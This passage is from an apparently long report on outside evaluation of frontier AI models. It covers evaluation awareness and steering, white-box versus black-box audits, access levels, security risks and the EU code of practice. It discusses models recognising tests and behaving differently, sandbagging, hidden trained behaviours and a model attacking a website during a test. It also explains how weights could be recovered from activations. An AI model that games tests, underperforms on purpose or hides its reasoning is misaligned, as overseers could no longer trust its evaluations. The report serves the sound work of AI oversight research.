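Anthropic instead altered Opus 4.6's activations, a technique called steering. It first recorded them while the model read pairs of sentences, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and another describing an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction, or vector, that roughly represents the idea of being tested. Anthropic then suppressed this direction during the model's behavioural tests. As a control, it did the same with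 vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving.

Suppressing the vector for testing and conversation made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Its overall rate of misbehaviour rose above that of the unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. In scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero.

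The experiment cannot separate two explanations for this result. The obvious one is that Opus 4.6 would help criminals somewhat more in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model notices that a request is suspicious, which it would also do with real criminals. If so, steering removes a working safeguard and makes the model look worse than it is.

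The near-zero result for blackmail is less reassuring than it looks, because steering did not remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if any description suggested reasoning about a test. Awareness fell substantially under steering but remained fairly common, even though the model had almost stopped mentioning it.

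That counting rule can produce many false positives. If the oracle wrongly detected awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). The drop in flagged transcripts under steering is therefore better evidence than the rate that remained.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

In a May 2026 paper written with AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, Apollo argued that outside evaluators need to be able to run such experiments themselves. The paper's central claim is that evaluators must now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, given how much the measured effects vary, but it is a sensible working assumption when a developer cites a model's good behaviour as proof of safety.

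Apollo Research wants, at a minimum, access to a model's raw reasoning, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. Raw reasoning can show when a model explicitly suspects a test and help to distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake. Its value depends on how the developer trained the model, because rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its thoughts. Anthropic tried to keep the content of Opus 4.6's reasoning from affecting its rewards, but a technical error let this happen in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. An outsider who reads only the reasoning would not know about the error. The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* similarly urges governments to make sure that models' reasoning stays readable.

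Versions with fewer safeguards may reveal tendencies that safety training suppresses but doesn't remove. However, such a version is a different model from the one released. If it schemes, the evaluator learns what tendency safety training needed to counter, but still has to find out whether any of it remains in the released model.

Apollo also wants access to activations, to find deceptive goals or awareness that the model does not write down. It considers activations harder than outputs to disguise through training. That is plausible, but six months later Donnelly and colleagues found that current methods of reading activations can fail on a fairly easy case.

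Nobody can normally check such a method, because there is no independent record of when a model privately suspected a test. The researchers created one by altering Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights. They first trained it on invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep both the symbol and any talk of tests out of its reasoning, leaving the § in the final answer as the record.

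The researchers tried ten linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a pattern in the activations), 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. They built all of these from the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol § meant. None consistently did better than chance at predicting whether § would appear.

I don't think this refutes Apollo's proposal. When a prompt identified it as one of the fictional models, the altered Qwen added the symbol to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of the harmful requests in a benchmark called HarmBench and 0.2% of scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test. Recognising an exam may look quite different inside a model from suspecting a trap. Anthropic's methods also differed from these, and its oracle came from an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. Still,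 Donnelly and colleagues give a good reason to treat figures such as 6.5% and 29% as rough signals until someone has checked the methods behind them.

### Why developers restrict this access

Developers withhold reasoning and internals mainly to protect their intellectual property and keep their models secure. Competitors could use a leading model's raw reasoning to train their own. Outsiders could also reconstruct parts of the model, and fine-tuning can remove its safeguards, so an evaluator's account becomes a target for thieves. Security concerns have grown as models have become more capable, and OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and limits who can use them, even among its own staff.

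In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers what level of access they had given outside evaluators at most. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported giving API access to a helpful-only model, and Google DeepMind reported giving black-box access with the safety filters off.

Apollo thinks developers can give evaluators deeper access and still protect trade secrets and weights if the evaluators work in isolated environments, but it leaves the technical details to future research. Apollo has an interest in wider access, since it tests models for all the leading developers and would be able to do more.

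Apollo's most practical proposal is what it calls a steerable endpoint, which would let an evaluator switch on the steering that the developer already uses in its own tests. The evaluator could then repeat Anthropic's experiments on new scenarios without seeing any activations. Providing this should take modest resources for a company that has already built the tool, and the added security risk seems small, although a steered model may be somewhat easier to misuse.

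The evaluator would have to trust the developer's choice of vector, though. Anthropic tried four vectors related to evaluation awareness on Opus 4.6, and only one had a sizeable effect on the model's behaviour. An outside evaluator given one of the other three might have concluded that suspecting a test made little difference to the model.

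## How deep access must go: the paper on black-box audits and the replies to it

Apollo's call for white-box access extends an argument that three of its researchers made two years earlier with 18 co-authors. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that outsiders cannot examine an AI system rigorously if they can only send inputs and read outputs. At the time, all publicly known outside tests of the leading closed models were limited to this. Casper and colleagues feared that the practice would become a legal standard. Google had already told European lawmakers in 2021 that checking inputs and outputs would always be better than reading source code.

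The paper on black-box audits uses "audit" for any structured evaluation of a model or the methods behind it. Most of its argument therefore applies to tests like METR's and AISI's, as well as to checks against a stated standard.

### Five limits of black-box testing

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box tests unreliable for finding rare failures, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model to harmful behaviour). The choice of inputs also shapes the result. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to those questions alone.

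Their other three objections concern what a tester can learn from a result. An outsider who sees only the whole system cannot study its filters separately from the model. Explanations based on outputs often mislead, and a language model's own account of a decision tends not to match how the model reached it. A developer who knows only which inputs failed can do little except train on them, which may not fix the cause of the failures.

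AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards support the point about testing parts separately, since AISI could test some defences with others switched off. But the help OpenAI described did not include weights or activations, so this kind of testing does not always require white-box access.

### Two examples: a probe and a fine-tuned copy

White-box access gives a tester a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. The tester can use them to search for inputs that produce a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Without this access, a tester can estimate the gradients from many queries, or develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. Attacks developed on open models have worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Gradient methods also find attack strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to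 try.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, to show what a tester can learn from activations. An evaluator might want to know whether a model answers differently depending on whether users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the evaluator writes pairs of conversations that differ only in that remark and compares the answers. One clear, repeatable difference proves sycophancy, but even a thousand pairs with matching answers can't rule it out on untested topics.

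With white-box access, the evaluator can record the model's activations during these conversations and train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe does no better than chance on new conversations, the model may not represent the user's politics, in which case it could not tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues call this stronger evidence than a set of matching answers.

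The example works less well in practice. A capable model has to represent what users say about themselves to follow the conversation, so the probe will usually succeed, but the model may not use the information the probe finds. A failed probe is also inconclusive. None of Donnelly and colleagues' ten probes could reliably predict the § symbol, although the model must have held the information somewhere to print it. To find out whether a model uses the information, an evaluator can alter the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. That also requires white-box access, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

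The paper's argument about fine-tuning has held up better. Models learn harmful knowledge from internet text, and developers then train them to withhold it. By 2024, several studies had shown that further training on a few examples could undo almost all of that protection. An evaluator can use this by testing the model on a dangerous task, fine-tuning a copy on a few good answers, and testing the copy on the same task. A few examples are not enough to teach a model virology, so a large jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability.

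*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried this on models that underperform on purpose. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Its black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model too well. But training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out their full performance.

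Training sometimes raised the scores of honest models as well, so a higher score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that a model deceived its testers, but it matters much less for judging whether the model is dangerous, because the higher score is informative whatever caused the lower one.

Later evidence gives less support to the idea that looking inside a model works better than questioning it. *AuditBench* (2026) measured how often an agent with various tools could identify a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to hide. Black-box tools that helped the agent question the model worked best. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. Some of the hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, showed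 up in ordinary answers, which may have favoured questioning.

This result weakens the case for accepting extra security risk to find behaviours that good questioning would reveal anyway. It does not refute Casper and colleagues, because an evaluator with white-box access can still question the model. Casper and colleagues also concede that white-box tools lag behind what auditors need.

### What information about the model adds

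Outside-the-box access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Fine-tuning a large model well can depend on settings that took the developer weeks or months to find. An evaluator who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on the gaps. Training data can also reveal problems that nobody would think to ask a model about. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used datasets and found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

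A developer's staff can also help auditors. After METR, then called ARC Evals, tested Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. But Casper and colleagues warn that too much influence from the developer would undermine an audit's independence. METR faced this trade-off between help and independence when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol using technical guidance and benchmark scores from OpenAI.

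### Cathy O'Neil's reply

In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor who blogs as mathbabe, rejected all five criticisms. She audits systems that already make decisions about people. She does not have to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical records she can get to see how the system treated real people.

O'Neil thinks auditors should establish whether a system is harming people and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find fixable ones. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons. She thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense.

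She is largely right about the systems she audits. Suppose a lender approved 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 55% of 10,000 equally qualified applicants from another. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the five-point gap is about seven standard errors, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The auditor can establish this without seeing the lender's model. Next year's applicants will probably resemble last year's, so the records are also a good guide to how the system will treat them.

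An unreleased frontier model has no such records, and the failures that worry evaluators may be rare or depend on inputs someone chose deliberately. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular four-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{16}$ such phrases, so a billion random queries would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of including the right one.

O'Neil's disregard for a system's reasoning also depends on the system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A simple credit-scoring formula processes test cases and real loan applications in the same way, but frontier models often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) has the same problem. It takes the middle position that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that the need for deeper access depends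 on the context. But it also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, which evaluation awareness makes doubtful for frontier models.

Other parts of O'Neil's reply do apply to frontier models. Testing the whole product, including its filters, is a good way to check whether it is safe for its current users, though it would not show what a thief could do with a stolen model without the filters. Her division between auditing and repair also makes sense, although AISI and OpenAI benefited from working closely on OpenAI's safeguards.

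Her reply about explanations is weaker for the systems she audits than for frontier models. In the European Union, for instance, people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation. If black-box explanations are unreliable, as both sides agree, a company that must truthfully explain why it refused someone a loan may need to look inside the system.

### Three levels of access

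Casper also co-wrote the January 2026 paper on expanding external access, in which Charnock and colleagues divide access into the model, information about it and time. They combine the three dimensions into access levels, partly to give a concrete meaning to the "appropriate" access that the European code requires. (The AI Assurance Levels have a similar name but grade audits rather than access.)

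| | AL1 | What AL2 adds | What AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
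| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues describe how much confidence each level provides, but do not list what an evaluator could rule out. Some of this can be inferred from the tools available at each level. At AL1, an evaluator can largely rule out refusal as the reason a model failed, since the helpful-only version should attempt any request. The model may still have a dormant ability or be underperforming deliberately. Fine-tuning at AL2 makes both explanations much less likely but cannot exclude them. At AL3, an evaluator can compare a summary of the developer's own tests with the transcripts and rule out misreporting. Even at AL3, an evaluator cannot rule out a hidden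 tendency to deceive, because methods for reading activations are still unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Access to output probabilities, for example, reduces the number of runs an evaluator needs. But a full internal report is of little use to an evaluator without time to read it. By their standard, none of the disclosed testing windows that miclchen compiled was long enough even for AL1.

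They believe frontier companies could already provide AL2 but regard AL3 as more experimental. In January 2026, they reported that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### The security case against wide access

Deeper access also gives outsiders more to leak, steal or damage. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) catalogue these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier AI companies, and Google supported the project. RUSI's first recommendation, however, is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

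Hurel and colleagues list seven risks in their taxonomy. Someone could steal a model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material could leak by accident, a thief could use an evaluator's credentials, or an account could stay open after the test ended. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates these risks, and the possible use of the model as a weapon, for eight types of access. They rate a risk high when the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium when it helps significantly and low when it contributes only indirectly. The table shows three of the eight types, and a dash means they gave no rating.

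| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding the model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use as a weapon | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
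| Access after the test ends | Medium | – | High |

Letting an evaluator read a model's internals but not change them carries a high risk of theft, because someone could copy the weights. The risk of accidental exposure is also high, since a badly configured storage folder could expose the weights to strangers. The risk of someone rebuilding the model is medium, because the architecture reveals part of the design but not the whole training process. Knowledge of the internals can also help an attacker target the safeguards, and a thief with a researcher's credentials could get all of this.

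But this category combines weights with activations, and an evaluator using a probe needs only the activations. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a high rating for theft seems excessive. The ratings also measure how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative.

Their closest real example is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against handing out copies, but it is little evidence of the risk from evaluators who never receive one. Another example is OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own models. DeepSeek would have needed only the API access that customers get.

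Hurel and colleagues mostly leave out harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Two months after they published, an OpenAI model attacked a real website during Irregular's misconfigured test, and better protection of the weights would not have prevented the attack.

Their use of access levels also adds to a confusion they want to reduce. They recommend a shared vocabulary and adopt levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but move access to raw written reasoning from AL1 to AL2. Two evaluators who both report AL1 access could therefore have had quite different evidence, depending on whose definition they used.

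For most of these risks, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual protections and assign responsibility for them. The developer would guard against theft by providing a secure environment that prevents anyone from exporting the model. Both sides would arrange to log sessions, screen staff and destroy data afterwards. Hardware security keys would make stolen passwords less useful, and credentials would expire automatically.

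Their table of protections has no entry for tampering, although tampering is a main reason they rate write access as the riskiest type. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list under safeguard bypass, reduces part of this risk. A developer could reduce it further by giving evaluators a separate copy of the model on the developer's servers, never using that copy to serve customers, and deleting it after the test.

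### Access without a copy of the weights

Casper and colleagues propose letting evaluators use white-box methods through an API. The evaluator sends instructions, and the developer's servers run them on the real model and return only the results. Apollo's steerable endpoint would be a narrow version of this. The hard part is deciding which results are safe to return, because results can reveal information about the weights even if the developer withholds the weights themselves.

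For example, suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of 4,000 activations, $x$, by a matrix of weights, $W$, to produce $y = Wx$. An evaluator who sees $x$ and $y$ for 4,000 independent inputs can arrange them as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and recover the weights:

$$W = YX^{-1}$$

The evaluator now has every weight in that layer without downloading any. By contrast, a probe's accuracy score reveals almost nothing about them. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

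Another option is for the developer to run the tests. Evaluators develop a test with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit it for the developer to run on the real model. This protects the weights well, but a test that works on the mock may fail on the real model, and following up a surprising result takes another submission. The evaluator also has to trust the developer to run the right checkpoint.

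Two technologies could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer where an evaluator's test could run on the developer's weights without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think both must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

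Enclaves might also ease a conflict between security and independence. The session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend could help catch a thief, but they could also show the developer how the evaluators test. The developer could then train the model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

Evaluators can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. On-site evaluators can have full access and pursue surprising results immediately, but they could still leak what they remember. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. But they acknowledge that without outside legal rules, a developer may have less power over visiting auditors than over its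 own staff.

### Which claims need which access

The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Access needed |
|---|---|
| A deployed system treats two groups differently | Its decisions and records of the people affected |
| A model can carry out a dangerous task | Black-box access, since a genuine success is enough |
| A product resists a specified kind of attack | Black-box access to the whole product; separate access to its safeguards helps to find flaws |
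| A model probably lacks a dangerous ability | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning, with enough time to use them |
| A model behaves well when it does not suspect a test | Evidence from real use, or the ability to alter activations |
| A developer ran the tests it reports | Internal logs and transcripts, which even full access to the weights cannot replace |

Casper et al. and O'Neil disagree less about method than their titles suggest, because they are mostly discussing different claims. The dispute over method is about how much current white-box tools can find that good questioning would miss.

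Hurel and colleagues accept that deeper access allows more rigorous evaluation, but say it is also harder to secure and does more damage if security fails. Developers also have self-interested reasons to refuse it. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or weak risk management, which might damage a company's reputation or lead to legal liability.

Outsiders will often struggle to tell why a developer refused access, but they can check whether it already gives similar access to others. In 2023, for example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. Evaluators would need to train on more dangerous examples than most customers do, which adds some risk, but the weights would still stay on the company's servers. A developer that sells fine-tuning to the public should therefore have to explain why it cannot offer fine-tuning to a vetted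 evaluator.

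## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, companies that offer the most capable AI models must by law test them for large-scale dangers. Most of these companies have also signed a code of practice that commits them to outside evaluations, though the commitment has exceptions and the developer initially decides whether they apply. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

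### The AI Act and the code

The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. Systemic risks are large-scale risks, for instance to public health or security, that arise specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

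These developers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market.

The code describes how to carry out these duties. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. Only the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with systemic risk. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the computing threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon become a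 poor guide to which models are most advanced.

Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. In *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm AKD expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine.

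A developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Act requires adversarial testing but does not require outsiders to do it. A non-signatory can therefore argue that its internal tests are adequate, and the Commission would have to decide whether they are.

### What counts as a rigorous test

Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. The assessment must always cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. At earlier stages, signatories can run lighter tests that do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment. A company could therefore use a model internally for months before any outsider tests it.

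Appendix 3 contains the standards and begins by requiring "high scientific and technical rigour". The first element is internal validity, which means that a result is accurate for the test itself. The glossary suggests large enough samples, repeated runs and close inspection of transcripts, but it gives no figures, so a developer could not tell from it whether ten runs, the number AISI used on The Last Ones, are enough.

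External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, as AISI did when it noted that nobody was defending its simulated network. The third element, reproducibility, means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

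Elicitation must be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which means what developers generally accept as best, so a company cannot defend weak elicitation by showing that its rivals do the same. At a minimum, elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model. It must also match the conditions in which people will use the model, including the harness. If customers will get a harness that keeps the model's reasoning between moves, as one of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did, a score from one that deletes it would not be enough.

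Developers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix lists fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time as possible measures, but it gives no way to tell when the remaining risk is small enough. Apollo and others have had trouble with evaluation awareness, so probably nobody could have written a rule for judging this in 2025.

Developers must also test their safeguards, including under attack. The more a release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. If a company says that a model with dangerous biological knowledge is safe because classifiers block requests for that knowledge, it must test those classifiers more thoroughly than if the model lacked the knowledge.

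### Access, resources and time

The people who run the evaluations need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. They must also receive enough access, information, time, computing power and engineering support to do the job. These requirements apply to both a developer's own staff and outside evaluators.

| Subject | Decisive words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
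| The model | "adequate access", with activations and gradients "as appropriate" | Whether outputs and a helpful-only version are sometimes enough |
| Information | Relevant training data and past results, "as appropriate" | Whether evaluators can read full internal reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days is "appropriate for most" risks and methods | Which tests need less, and which need more |
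| Computing | "adequate compute budgets" | How many attempts or tokens a model should get |
| Outside evaluators | "adequately qualified" | Who settles a disagreement about an evaluator's skill |

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. That at least rules out denying access only because it is inconvenient. It does not define "adequate" at all. (The access levels AL1 to AL3 are an attempt to give these words content.)

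The sentence that mentions 20 business days begins with "For example", so the figure is not a minimum, although people often describe it as one. A developer could argue that a week is appropriate for rerunning an established test on a slightly changed model. The three working days that AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would be harder to defend, because Appendix 3 counts the time needed to design or adapt a test, fix its bugs and analyse the results. Even so, a short window for one evaluator does not prove a breach, because another team may have had longer to study the same danger.

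### When outsiders must test a model

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. "Independent" means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The definition does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. A large evaluator could probably accept one payment without depending on it, but a small nonprofit that gets most of its income from one developer probably could not.

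Without the evaluators' permission, the developer may not store or analyse what they type or what the model answers. This protects the evaluators' methods but conflicts with the session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend, so the developer and evaluators would need to agree in advance on what can be logged.

The first exception applies if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any sufficiently well-understood model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can also serve if it has completed the full assessment and the Commission's AI Office has received the report on it. The developer must then show three things about the new model:

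- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No other known difference would make it materially more dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute summarises this exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". The code's text sets a weaker requirement: the developer must justify its judgement but needs no outside proof.

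The second exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, when people are already using the model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe are exempt from this access requirement as well. The developer cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

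### One invented release

Suppose a signatory wants to replace its model Alder 1 with Alder 2. Alder 1 completed the full assessment a year ago, so the company uses it as the reference model for all four dangers.

| Danger | Alder 2 compared with Alder 1 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Benchmark score rises from 40% to 58% | Required, and a qualified evaluator is available |
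| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Same scores | Not required |
| Loss of control | Score on sabotage tasks rises from 31% to 32%, which the company considers immaterial | Not required |
| Manipulation | Scores rise clearly, but no qualified evaluator answers the public call | Not required |

The company can lawfully release Alder 2 with an outside evaluation of only one of four dangers. If it waits for the public call to close before starting the cyber tests, it needs 40 business days, or eight weeks. It can avoid most of that delay by searching for evaluators while the model is still in training.

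The loss-of-control result is the most worrying, because a model that recognises the tests could score low on purpose. The company must try to prevent this in its benchmarks, but it runs them itself and uses the results to decide whether anyone else needs to check the model.

Chance could also hide an increase. If the sabotage benchmark has only 100 tasks and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 percentage points. A measured rise of one point would then be compatible with a true rise of ten. The code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which ought to rule out relying on such a small test, but it does not specify how wide the margin must be.

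Small increases can add up over several releases. Once Alder 2 has completed its assessment, it can become the reference for Alder 3, even though no outsider tested it for loss of control. If each of ten successors scores one point higher than the last, the tenth will score ten points above the last model that outsiders tested. The AI Office could object that the combined increase is material, but the code does not require the company to use a model that outsiders have tested as the reference.

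The company must justify its use of both exceptions in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report must also describe each evaluation team's access, give the results, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. For the cyber tests, the company must say whether and how the outside evaluator's input affected its decision to release, but it does not have to follow the evaluator's advice.

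The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public may see only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

### How a company's own thresholds fit the code

Each signatory to the code writes its own framework and defines "risk tiers" for the four dangers. The tiers must be measurable, be defined by capability and include at least one that the model has not reached. The code does not set a level of danger at which a release must stop, but a signatory that decides the risk is unacceptable cannot go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

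METR (2025) published a sample framework that any company can copy, with separate parts for similarly safe models, qualified teams and adequate resources. It mixes example wording with placeholders, and METR cautions that it is not necessarily METR's ideal framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a signatory could read the rule about tiers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its higher biological threshold, so one tier remained above the model. It is less clear that CB-2 is "measurable", since Anthropic had to rely on judgement rather than a numerical cut-off. I think using judgement is a defensible reading of the rule, because a single score would have been a worse guide, but it makes the decision hard for the AI Office to check.

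The code also requires a safety margin to account for weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 but added extra safeguards anyway, and these serve as that margin. Under a stricter reading, however, the doubtful case would have counted as crossing the threshold.

OpenAI may have a different problem with GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical for cyberattacks, the company would have to add one to comply with the code. It could not use another kind of criterion instead, because the code allows that only for dangers outside the four it specifies.

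### Objections from developers and evaluators

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Both complaints have some merit. Companies cannot be sure how a regulator will interpret "adequate", and the duty to use outside evaluators is more specific than anything in the Act. But Meta could avoid the code's extra commitments by not signing, though it would then have to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

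The Frontier Model Forum points out that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure outside assessments. The second exception allows for this by letting a developer release its model if it has searched properly and found no evaluator, but this weakens the code where evaluators are scarce. Developers could reduce the shortage by funding evaluators, though the requirement of financial independence limits how much any one developer can pay.

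Security is another objection to deep access. The code lets developers consider the risk to the model when they decide what access is adequate, but they must then take suitable security measures for the evaluation. A developer that refuses access to activations on security grounds should therefore have to explain why a protected environment would not be enough.

The vague wording makes it harder for evaluators to negotiate access, because companies can cite the same words in their own favour. The drafters' answer was that the AI Office should keep adding guidance as the technology develops. That is reasonable for technical methods, which change quickly, but less persuasive for the time allowed for evaluations, since the drafters had a figure of 20 business days and chose to present it as an example.

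### What the Commission can demand

A voluntary evaluator has to accept whatever access a developer gives it, but Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

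The article does not mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. A draft of the detailed rules covered weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, according to the law firm CMS. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises them as covering the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the procedure for fines.

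Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one ground for a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response. The Union's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

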